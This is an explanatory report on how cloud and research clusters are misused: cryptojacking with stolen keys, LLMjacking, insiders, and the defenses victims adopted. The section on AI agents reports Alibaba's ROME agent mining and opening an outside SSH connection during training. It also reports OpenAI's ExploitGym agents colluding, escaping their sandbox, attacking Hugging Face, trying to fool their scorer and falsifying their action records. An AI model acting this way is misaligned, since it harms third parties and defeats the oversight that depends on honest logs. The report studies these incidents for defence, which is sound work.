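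In version 2.59, a worker machine ignores its token unless the administrator changes a setting, so it cannot join a head node that requires one. An administrator in a hurry may find it simpler to turn off the token login everywhere.

Attackers can also steal a token from a machine that stores it, because Ray keeps it in an unencrypted file by default. The token never expires, and anyone who copies it can run any program on the cluster. PCPJack already searches infected machines for secrets in files and environment variables. Ray also sends the token unencrypted over ordinary web connections, so its documentation still warns users not to expose a cluster to the internet without adding encryption.

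## How do thieves run miners on other people's cloud GPUs?

A miner on a hijacked Ray cluster mostly runs on machines the owner was already renting. A thief who controls the owner's whole cloud account can rent more machines at the owner's expense, including GPU machines the owner has never used.

Thieves run miners on cloud GPUs by stealing the keys to an account, finding a management page or machine-learning tool that somebody left open to the internet, or opening accounts under false pretenses and never paying. The account holder gets the bill in the first two cases, and the cloud provider loses the money in the third.

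### Ten minutes from login to miner

On November 2, 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, detected thieves using stolen keys to mine cryptocurrency in several customers' accounts, according to The Hacker News (2025). AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* gives the best description of how they worked. The keys gave the thieves nearly full control of the accounts. AWS has not said how the thieves got the keys.

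The thieves first read each account's quotas, the limits on how many machines of each type a customer can run at once. They then sent AWS dry-run requests to start machines. AWS responds to a dry run by reporting whether the real request would be allowed, without starting anything. This let the thieves find out what the account could do before any charges appeared.

The thieves had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. They created dozens of container clusters, sometimes more than 50 in one attack. In the example AWS published, they asked for ten copies of the mining container with 16 processor cores each. If they did the same on 50 clusters, they would have had 8,000 cores.

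The thieves also created 14 auto scaling groups. An auto scaling group keeps a set number of machines running and replaces any that stop. Each group started with 20 machines and could grow to 999. Some groups requested GPU and other AI machines at spot prices, the discounted rate for spare capacity that AWS can take back at short notice. Others requested ordinary machines at full price. AWS has separate quotas for spot and full-price machines, so the thieves could use up both. When the groups could get no more machines, the thieves started others directly until they had used the rest of the quota.

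AWS did not publish any of the victims' bills. The p4d, a type of GPU machine on the thieves' list, costs $32.77 an hour at full price, so 20 of them would cost about $655 an hour, or $15,700 a day. These figures illustrate the risk rather than estimate anyone's loss, because the spot price is lower and many accounts' quotas would not allow 20 of these machines.

The thieves then made the machines harder to remove by turning on termination protection, a setting meant to stop customers from deleting an important server by accident. The owner had to turn the setting off before deleting each machine. A prepared team can do that with a short script, but an automatic cleanup tool might fail and leave the miners running overnight.

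Replacing the stolen key would not have shut the thieves out. They had created a new user with its own password and key, and had given it permission to send email through Amazon, probably for phishing. They had also set up a small program that anyone on the internet could call without logging in.

AWS noticed that someone was using the keys from unfamiliar networks and making requests that were unusual for those accounts. The new machines also contacted known mining pools. Dry runs are an earlier warning sign in an organization that doesn't normally use them, but in this campaign they came only minutes before the miners.

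AWS credits the discovery to a monitoring service it sells, and did not say how many customers were affected. The thieves' container image was downloaded more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public library of such images. But one account with 50 clusters of ten containers could produce 500 downloads, and more if the containers restarted, so the number of victims could be in the hundreds or fewer.

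### More quota, more regions

Cloud providers divide their data centers into regions, and a customer usually has a separate quota in each. A thief who has used up the quota in one region can move to the next. A 2023 Microsoft study of attacks on customers of its Azure cloud includes a chart of one thief doing this with GPU machines. The thief worked through the regions in three hours and repeated the pattern across several hijacked subscriptions, the units by which Azure bills customers.

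Some thieves raised the quotas first. This is risky for them because the provider reviews the requests, some of which need a support ticket. In some cases they raised the quotas as much as a month before starting any machines. An administrator who noticed the increase would have had weeks to ask who needed the extra capacity, compared with minutes in the AWS campaign.

Thieves with enough control over an account sometimes moved the victim's subscription into another organization's directory, which hid part of their activity from the victim's administrators. The move also split the logs between two organizations, so investigators had trouble reconstructing what had happened.

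The attacks Microsoft saw ran up more than $300,000 in computing fees. Nearly all the compromised accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, and investigators found no sign that anyone had guessed the passwords, so Microsoft thought leaked credentials were probably the most common way in. In other large campaigns against student and pay-as-you-go accounts, Microsoft saw thieves try common passwords on many accounts, or intercept logins as users typed them.

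The most useful warning signs in the 2023 study depend on what is normal for the customer. In one case, the user who started the machines had never started any before, nobody in the organization had used GPUs, and the machines were in regions the organization did not normally use. Thieves also installed GPU drivers on many machines at once. Other thieves caused a burst of failed requests as they tried one machine type after another and hit quotas. These signs would be much harder to spot at a company that trains AI models every day than at one that only runs a website.

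### A thief who rented a GPU for five minutes

Stolen keys don't always lead to mining. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an AWS break-in that the security company Sysdig observed on November 28, 2025. The victim had left working keys in public storage, next to documents for an AI system. The intruder was searching for storage areas with names typical of AI tools, and the victim's had such names.

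The keys belonged to a user with limited permissions, who could nevertheless change the code of small programs that ran inside the account. One of these programs had administrator rights. The intruder replaced its code three times, and the last version created a new key for an administrator and returned it in the program's output. This took eight minutes from the theft of the first key. The intruder went on to use five user accounts and six roles, which are sets of permissions that a user can temporarily take on. (Sysdig's count of 19 identities includes 14 separate sessions with those six roles.)

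Brucato and Clark thought a language model had helped the intruder. The code was long and tidy for something written so quickly, and one script tried to download training software from an Anthropic repository that does not exist. The intruder also tried to enter accounts with made-up numbers such as 123456789012. That number is weaker evidence than the repository, because Amazon uses it as a placeholder in its documentation and the intruder could have copied it.

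The intruder checked that the account kept no record of what users sent to AI models, then ran nine models at the victim's expense through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting them. The intruder also tried five times to start a GPU machine named "stevan-gpu-monster", but AWS had no capacity. A smaller p4d machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs did start, and the intruder shut it down after five minutes. At $32.77 an hour, those five minutes cost about $2.70, and a month would have cost roughly $23,600.

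Sysdig reported no miner, and Brucato and Clark could not tell why the intruder wanted the machine or gave it up so soon. One script would have installed software for training AI models and opened a notebook page to the internet, so that someone could use the GPUs without an AWS login. This would suit a thief who planned to resell the machine, since a buyer could just open the page, or one who wanted to train a model and expected to lose the stolen keys.

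### Consoles and AI tools left open

In the best-known early case of an open console, the security company RedLock reported in February 2018 that Tesla had left a console for Kubernetes, the container management system, on the internet without a password. Intruders used it to run miners. They kept processor use low and hid the address of their mining server behind Cloudflare, a service that sits between websites and their visitors, so load alarms and lists of known mining pools were unlikely to catch them. The console also exposed keys to Tesla's storage on AWS, which held vehicle data. Tesla said that it had closed the hole within hours of learning about it and that the effects seemed limited to internal test cars. Neither Tesla nor RedLock published the cost of the mining.

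Two years later, Microsoft reported that attackers were mining on tens of Kubernetes clusters through Kubeflow, a set of tools for running machine learning on them. Kubeflow's dashboard was normally accessible only from inside the cluster, but some users had opened it to the internet for convenience, as others did with Ray dashboards. In 2021 Microsoft described another campaign, in which the attackers started mining containers on many Kubeflow clusters at the same moment. They used official images of TensorFlow, a common machine-learning program, including the GPU version. The image names would have looked normal to an administrator, so the simultaneous start was the better clue.

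Attackers now also target AI gateways, programs that pass a company's requests to outside language models and hold the keys to the accounts billed for them. *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July that attackers were using such gateways to mine cryptocurrency. In August, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), a Microsoft investigation, described attacks on exposed LiteLLM gateways that involved both mining and credential theft. A gateway usually has no GPU because the models run elsewhere, so its keys are probably worth more to a thief than its processors.

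Owners have little time to correct a mistake, because attacks on exposed AI services begin within hours of the service appearing in internet scan results, according to Techzine. Once a miner is running, the owner may not be able to trust the GPU readings. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes a miner that was installed through an exposed part of Ray and altered the Nvidia software that reports how busy a GPU is.

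### Ten thousand imaginary students

Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III of Omaha, Nebraska, opened his own accounts with two large cloud providers under various names, including that of a company called MultiMillionaire LLC, and used them to mine Ether, Litecoin and Monero without paying.

New customers usually start with low limits, so Parks had to persuade the providers to raise them. He falsely told one that he was building an online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously", according to the US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. The providers also let him defer payment, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024). This gave him more time to mine before payment was due.

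The providers asked Parks about his strange usage and growing unpaid bills, but he evaded their questions. Reddick's *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* reports that he had five accounts at one provider, and twice began using a new one within a day of the provider suspending the last for nonpayment and fraud. The Register reported that he started tens of thousands of powerful machines over the eight months. Microsoft allowed mining on some types of Azure subscription at the time, so at least there the problem was the lying and the unpaid bills rather than the mining.

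The indictment did not name the providers, but DCD pointed out that their headquarters, in Seattle and Redmond, matched those of Amazon and Microsoft. The Seattle company's subsidiary lost $2.58 million and the Redmond company $969,731, about $3.55 million in total. Parks mined coins worth just over $970,000. (The near match with the Redmond company's loss is a coincidence.)

Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit a Mercedes-Benz and $500,000, about half the value of what he mined. The judge postponed deciding how much he must repay the providers.

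### A losing trade on someone else's bill

Parks used about $3.66 of computing for each dollar of cryptocurrency he mined. A customer who paid for that computing to mine the same amount would have lost roughly $2.6 million. Parks's own costs were small, and he boasted in a video that he had spent ten days writing a script and then "didn't work the rest of the year."

Microsoft says that mining in the cloud is not financially viable for anyone who pays for the machines. A thief can profit because the victim pays. If a machine costs $32.77 an hour and mines 30 cents' worth of coins in that time, the thief gains 30 cents and the victim is billed $32.77. The thief has no reason to be efficient and earns more by starting more machines, so the victim's loss can be many times larger than the thief's income.

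| Case | Computing used | Coins mined | Cost per dollar mined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parks, 2021 | $3.55 million | Just over $970,000 | $3.66 |
| A former employee mining on an old employer's AWS account, 2020–2021 | Over $45,000 | Over $7,000 | About $6.40 |
| TeamTNT, estimated in 2022 | $430,000 | $8,100 | $53 |

The figures for the former employee come from the US Department of Justice's *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). The much higher ratio for TeamTNT, a hacking group that was probably one person, comes from Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022). That ratio is a different kind of number from the other two, though people often quote it as the general cost of cryptojacking.

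*The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) explains how Sysdig estimated the victims' costs without adding up their actual bills. Researchers found ten of the group's cryptocurrency wallets and traced payments of about 40 Monero to them, worth around $8,100 in April 2022. They then tried mining on various AWS machines and found that earning one Monero cost about $11,000 in rental fees. At that rate, 40 Monero would cost $440,000, close to the published figure.

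TeamTNT was known for breaking into servers that were already running. The owner of a rented server pays the same hourly price whether or not a miner is on it, unless the slowdown forces them to rent more. The $430,000 is therefore better read as the list price of the computing TeamTNT took than as extra money its victims paid. Sysdig thought it had missed some wallets, but finding more would raise both the cost and the income and leave the ratio of cost to income about the same. The price of Monero affects the ratio more, and if it had been twice as high, the ratio would have been about 26 to 1.

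The coins they mined also help explain the gap. The former employee and Parks both mined Ethereum when it paid unusually well on GPUs, though Parks mined other coins too. TeamTNT mined Monero on ordinary processors. Lang notes that GPU mining would have earned more, but most cloud machines had no GPU.

The legal figures also have a weakness, because they use the providers' prices. If the machines Parks used would otherwise have stood idle, the providers lost mostly the cost of electricity and wear, but if other customers wanted them, the loss was closer to the full price. A company whose key has been stolen is billed at the provider's price, although the provider may agree to waive some of it.

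### Does GPU mining still pay?

GPU mining became much less profitable in September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining. In February 2023, Microsoft compared how fast different GPUs could mine a smaller offshoot of Ethereum that still used mining. An A100 made 175 million guesses a second, seven times as many as the cheaper T4, but a miner's earnings also depend on the coin's value.

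If an A100 now earns a dollar a day, a p4d machine, which has eight of them, would bring the thief $8 a day and cost the victim $786. The victim would lose about $98 for every dollar the thief makes, a higher ratio than Sysdig estimated for TeamTNT, but the thief would still pay nothing for the $8. A thief with 100 such machines would make $800 a day while the victims' daily bill came to nearly $79,000. The dollar is only an assumption, since actual income varies with the coin's price and the number of people mining it.

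Thieves still seek GPUs. Those in the AWS campaign requested GPU machines, and the people behind the SANSAR miner took steps to hide GPU use. But the AWS thieves may not have wanted the machines for their GPUs. The one mining script that AWS described used CPUs, and a large GPU machine has many of those too (a p4d has 96 virtual cores). The thieves may have requested GPU machines simply because the account had unused quota for them.

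Thieves still run miners on ordinary servers. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes a botnet that found its control servers through four words in a poem. Its operators changed the words 11 times.

### Selling access instead

A thief who can start a GPU machine could rent it out instead of mining on it. At a fifth of the normal price, a p4d would bring in about $157 a day, almost twenty times the income in the mining example. But the thief would have to find customers who don't mind losing their work when the victim notices, while a mining pool accepts anyone and pays automatically.

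Access to language models is easier to sell than a GPU machine. The buyer can send a request and get an answer within seconds, and loses little if the access stops working the next day. The thief doesn't have to start any machines, so a GPU shortage like the one that stopped "stevan-gpu-monster" is no obstacle. Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some thieves resell access they have stolen from companies.

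Bills from stolen LLM access can grow faster than most mining bills. Some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026). A thief running miners would need about 127 p4d machines for 24 hours to cost a victim that much. The victims were in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region, and included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies. Some lost up to $1 million, according to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

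These figures come from Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on cases that its security company Mandiant investigated. Companies are more likely to call in investigators after a large loss, so the typical theft is probably smaller. The speed is easier to believe, because programs can send requests much faster than people can. Shivam (2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which someone made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, about 1,700 a second.

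In 2022 mining was the most common result of the cloud break-ins Sysdig saw. By 2026 Sysdig was calling LLMjacking "the new cryptomining" and describing an underground market for stolen access. Nobody seems to have published a count that compares the two, so it is too early to say that most thieves have switched from mining. A thief can also do both, by selling a gateway's model keys and leaving a miner running on the same server.

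Thieves may also keep the stolen access for themselves. In *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on December 1 that the thieves needed only ten days and that their victims paid for most of the campaign.

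## What have insiders and AI agents done with clusters they could already use?

Unlike thieves who mine cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts, people who already have an account on a cluster don't need to obtain someone else's credentials. The best-documented cases are a researcher who mined bitcoin on two American university supercomputers, engineers who did the same at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an intern at ByteDance who interfered with the training of an AI model. More recently, AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running commands and programs, have misused the clusters where their developers were training or testing them.

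### Bitcoin on two university supercomputers

The inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF) received reports that a researcher was mining bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. The researcher used more than $150,000 worth of computing to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000 at the time, according to insideHPC's *Researcher Suspended for Mining Bitcoins with NSF-Funded Supercomputer* (2014), which quotes the inspector general's report to Congress.

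The researcher, whom the report did not name, claimed to have been testing the computers. Fox News reported that both universities said nobody had authorized any tests. According to CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014), investigators also found evidence of attempts to hide the mining. Someone running a legitimate test would have little reason to hide it. The published accounts do not explain who first noticed the mining or how.

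Alexander and Cohen (2014) reported in *US Government Bans Professor for Mining Bitcoin with A Supercomputer* that the inspector general had recommended suspending the researcher from funding across the federal government. An auction of the bitcoin returned almost $820,000 to the NSF, according to a later edition of the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress*. The price of bitcoin had risen so much that the foundation got back more than five times what the computing had cost, although this did not help the scientists who could have used those hours.

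### Mining at a nuclear weapons laboratory

In February 2018, the institute in Sarov where Soviet scientists built their first nuclear weapon announced "an attempt at unauthorized use" of its equipment, including for cryptocurrency mining. The suspects were institute employees. The institute has some of Russia's most powerful supercomputers, on a network cut off from the internet, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*.

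The engineers tried to connect a supercomputer to the internet, which mining requires, and the attempt alerted the center's security department, according to ForkLog's *Nuclear Scientists Arrested in Russia for ‘Bitcoin Mining Plot’*. The same connection might have gone unnoticed on an ordinary university cluster, where thousands of programs contact outside machines every day.

The word "attempt" may have understated what happened. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that court materials described activity from May to September 2017, mostly at night and on unused computers, and put the damage at $17,700, or about $115 a day. If those dates are right, either the engineers avoided setting off the alarm for months or the security department took months to stop them.

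A court sentenced one employee, Rybkin, to three years and three months in a penal colony for offenses that included spreading a computer virus. A second, Andrei Shatokhin, received a four-year suspended sentence. The third, Denis Baykov, paid a fine of 450,000 rubles ($7,000), as The Moscow Times (2019) had reported a month earlier.

### The intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern on its commercial technology team in August 2024 for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model. It disclosed this only in October, after a report had spread on the messaging service WeChat, according to TechNode (2024). ByteDance has not explained how it noticed the interference.

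Social media posts claimed that the intern was angry about how the company allocated its computing resources. They said the sabotage had disrupted a cluster of more than 8,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars, the South China Morning Post reported. Other posts said the intern sat through meetings about the damage while "pretending to be clueless."

ByteDance called the figures for GPUs and losses "seriously exaggerated," according to Fortune (2024). It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large language models, and that the intern had no experience at its AI Lab. Futurism reported that some commenters under the company's statement did not believe this, but they were anonymous and offered no evidence that an outsider could check.

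By a rough calculation, the larger claims would require the sabotage to have wasted weeks of the entire cluster's time. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour to rent, 8,000 of them cost $480,000 a day, so a $10 million loss equals three weeks of the cluster's time and a $30 million loss equals about two months. This is possible if someone tampers with a long training run and nobody notices, because the whole run may then be worthless. But ByteDance has not published the number of GPUs or its own estimate of the loss, so the only confirmed facts are the interference and the dismissal.

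### A miner in the training run

ROME is an AI agent for programming and similar work. A team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba built it and trained it partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task with real software tools, a scorer grades the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Each attempt runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that is supposed to contain any damage.

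*Let It Flow* (2025), the team's technical report, describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the training servers for probing the internal network and sending traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong network setting or an outside intruder. But the alarms returned at irregular times over several training runs, and the team found from its training records that the agent had been running code at those times.

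The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened an SSH connection from one of the servers to an outside address, which would let someone at that address connect back in. Its tasks had not required either action.

The team inferred that the outside connection and the mining were both side effects of reinforcement learning. This is plausible for the outside connection, since an agent that gets better scores by exploring its surroundings may learn to explore more than it should. Mining is harder to explain because coins do not improve a score. The model may have been imitating mining scripts in its training data, or the agent may have installed a software package with a hidden miner. The timing shows that the agent's code produced the traffic, but not which explanation is correct. The agent's exact commands might show that, but the team did not publish them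 or say how much computing was lost.

The team's sandbox software can limit each sandbox's network access. Either those limits were not yet in place or they failed, and the separate firewall caught the traffic that got through.

### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent in the test has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code known as a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

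METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Some of the agents also got onto the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

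They began with Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and gained root on at least one, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They also obtained administrator-level access to a cluster, collected credentials for several internal services and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to controlling parts of several clusters in less than 13 hours.

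Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, confirmed that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets.

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the attack by having commercial AI models analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. In its disclosure, Hugging Face correctly identified the intruder as a system of AI agents, but it did not yet know whose they were.

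### What OpenAI saw, and when

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. By then, OpenAI had several signs that its agents were misbehaving.

| Date | What staff at OpenAI saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or its significance |
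| June 27 | A security alert about a machine scanning the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | An outage on the server that supplied agents with software, and signs that someone had taken it over | Staff took the server offline and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual use of credentials linked to that server | Staff began stopping ExploitGym runs and investigated |

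On July 20 investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and the two companies realized they were probably looking at the same incident.

The alert on July 19 came from a separate series of break-ins inside OpenAI. Agents gained root access to a machine in the company's research environment, then administrator control of a research cluster. They reached credentials for the service that stores the company's cloud secrets, and made network changes that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. A different internal model from the one that led the Hugging Face attack carried out part of this.

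OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. It rebuilt the cluster, shut down the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and delayed the training of its most advanced models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It has not said how much any of this cost. METR's investigation did not cover the break-ins at OpenAI, so OpenAI is the only source of information about them.

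### What were the agents after?

OpenAI (2026) first said on July 21 that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, METR's investigators reached a different conclusion after examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without hacking anything. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they began looking for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

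METR's explanation is better because most of these agents already had the flag and had little use for a stolen copy. OpenAI's August account still describes cheating by looking up solutions as a main cause, but it partly supports METR's explanation by adding that many agents continued the attack days after finding the right flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

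Many of the agents had been given tasks that may have no solution. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be highly persistent. Some agents recognized that they were going too far. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but then weighed this against reaching its goal.

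METR's investigators had wide access, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. They said these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

### Who is responsible?

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of testing dangerous technology without enough safeguards (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He called the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that every major AI laboratory faces it.

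A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model. This is misleading because the model that led the attack was for internal research and OpenAI never intended to release it.

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and agents that led each other astray. The company's own timeline casts doubt on "unexpected", because its responders had traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others, and OpenAI concedes that some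 early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI also notes that its public products have protections that the test lacked. In later experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. This result should reassure customers, but it complicates OpenAI's defense, because a test of hacking ability must let the agent hack its target but could still include clear instructions to leave other systems alone.

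The court has not yet ruled on any of this. The engineers in Sarov were held responsible for their own actions, but nobody can fine or imprison an agent, so the dispute is about what its developer should have foreseen and prevented.

### Why login checks did not help

A login check confirms that a user owns an account. The American researcher could have entered a password, a key and a one-time code and still started mining. A stricter login would not have stopped the ByteDance intern either, if the intern had access to the training system for work.

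OpenAI's agents had credentials too, because they needed them to install software. Many agents shared the same credential, so a login did not show which agent was acting. Later they obtained administrator credentials that the server accepted.

The victims who have explained how they noticed the misuse detected it from activity after login. Unexpected network connections revealed the miners in Sarov and at Alibaba. At OpenAI, the alert that finally led to action flagged credentials making requests that were unusual for them. All of these signals can be detected without knowing whether the user is an employee, an intruder or a program.

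Someone still has to interpret the signal correctly and, even after finding the cause, check whether the activity was authorized. Alibaba's team first suspected an outsider when the cause was its own training run. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the June alert to their own test but mistakenly let the test continue. The universities in the NSF case asked whether anyone had approved the researcher's supposed tests.

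Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, which gives defenders a signal they don't get from human insiders. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI worked this out afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

The records may also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, making it look as if they had run different commands. OpenAI reported the same day that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to check an agent's account of its actions against logs the agent cannot change, such as those of a separate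 firewall.

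## Which defenses did the victims adopt, and how well do they work?

Most outsiders who broke into research clusters used someone else's password or key, so the victims put much of their effort into stricter logins, which do little against insiders. San Diego began requiring codes from hardware tokens on its most critical machines after 2004, Karlsruhe introduced one-time codes in 2020, and Kyoto University decided to turn on two-factor authentication the day the Fugaku intrusion became public. Victims also patched faster, separated their networks and watched more closely for unusual activity.

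Few victims have published enough to show whether their repairs worked. The best evidence comes from NCSA in Illinois, one of the Stakkato intruder's victims, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Both let researchers study years of their security records.

### Making stolen logins expire

The user's phone and the server store the same secret number, and each combines it with the current time to calculate a one-time code. An altered SSH program can still record the code, but a thief who tries it an hour later will fail. The Stakkato intruder's routine would have failed at any site that required a code.

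A thief who copies a private key can keep guessing its passphrase for as long as the key remains valid. A short-lived certificate limits that time. The user logs in once with a password and a code, and the site signs a certificate stating that the user's key is valid for, say, 24 hours. After that, the site's machines reject the key.

Certificates would have helped the owners of the 430 keys that intruders collected at Fugaku. RIKEN emailed its users almost two days after the intrusion ended. If the keys had needed one-day certificates, the intruders could have used them only until the certificates expired, which would have been before the email arrived. But a script that copies data every night can't type the code needed to renew its certificate. KIT's compromise for such work was a key that lasts a month but can run only one command.

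These measures protect only the sites that adopt them. If a national center requires a code but a university cluster requires only a key, an intruder who finds a user's key for the university cluster can still log in there.

Successful attacks on NCSA became less frequent after it introduced two-factor login for its computing nodes in 2010–2011. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined reports on 227 successful attacks there between January 2002 and March 2022. Attackers most often got in through a legitimate user's account. The researchers call the decline a correlation and do not credit any one measure, because NCSA improved its logging and monitoring and hired more security staff at the same time, and attackers' habits may have changed.

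Attackers also continued to use stolen logins. Of the 11 successful attacks studied from 2018 to 2022, seven began with an existing user's account. Part of the reason may be that some users had not turned on two-factor authentication, which NCSA's policy required.

### A session that was already open

Berkeley Lab had spent three years moving about 1,000 users to one-time passwords when, in October 2010, intruders took over a cluster that required them. *Credential wars* (Krous and Sharma, 2011) reports that the lab's staff found an altered SSH server on the cluster, with a secret username and password built in, and a long-running connection that a legitimate user had opened from a university with a valid one-time password.

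The university's network logs showed that someone had downloaded a program for typing into other people's sessions. It works like this:

1. A user logs in to the university machine, and from there to the cluster in Berkeley.
2. An intruder with root access on the university machine inserts a command into the user's open session, as if the user had typed it.
3. The cluster receives the command through a connection it has already checked, and runs it.

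The intruder can't see the result of an injected command, but one command is enough to download and run another program. The user does see the result, though Krous and Sharma wondered whether anyone would recognize it as an attack. The injection program was about 70 lines long. The intruder claimed to have written it, but it was an exact copy of code that had been public since February 2000.

One-time passwords could not prevent an intruder from using SSH sessions that were already open, because the cluster checked the password only at the start of each session. Krous and Sharma had "no good ideas" for stopping the attack, since the intruder had root on a machine outside the lab's control. They recommended ending SSH sessions after a time limit, which gives an intruder fewer open sessions to use.

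Schechter and colleagues had already written an SSH option to avoid exposing the session at the university. It lets a user connect through an intermediate machine without running SSH on it. The user's laptop encrypts the session all the way to the final destination, so an intruder on the intermediate machine can't read it or type into it. OpenSSH has since added a similar option. Neither option helps if the intruder is on the laptop.

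### Hiding the next target

Intruders who have stolen a login can use known_hosts files to find other systems where it might work. An early version of Schechter and colleagues' study of these files collected more than 8,000 addresses from 92 systems, according to eWeek's *Researchers Reveal Holes in Grid* (2005). The final version covered 173 systems.

Without such a list, an intruder has to search for machines that accept a stolen login. Schechter and colleagues calculated that even if the login worked on 1,000 distant machines, an intruder trying internet addresses at random would need more than two million attempts on average to find the first. Many of those attempts would be rejected or go unanswered, and a long series of failures is easy to detect.

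Their remedy was to hash the machine names in the file. A hash function turns a name into a scrambled string that can't be directly reversed. When the user connects to a machine, SSH hashes its name and looks for a match. Each entry also includes a random number, called a salt, that goes into the calculation, so an attacker has to hash a guess ten times to test it against ten entries.

An attacker can still guess which machine an entry refers to. Checking whether it is on the same small network takes fewer than 256 calculations. Searching all possible internet addresses takes about two billion on average, which was a substantial job in 2005 but takes a modern GPU about a second. The researchers designed a stricter version in which an attacker would have to contact each machine to test a guess, which might set off alarms. But SSH could then no longer tell users that a familiar server's key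 had changed, which is one of the main reasons to keep the file. The option that OpenSSH added in 2005 uses the simplest version.

Many users evidently never turned on hashing for their known_hosts files. Six years later, Krous and Sharma still listed unhashed files among the reasons credential theft kept spreading.

### Keeping intruders from gaining root

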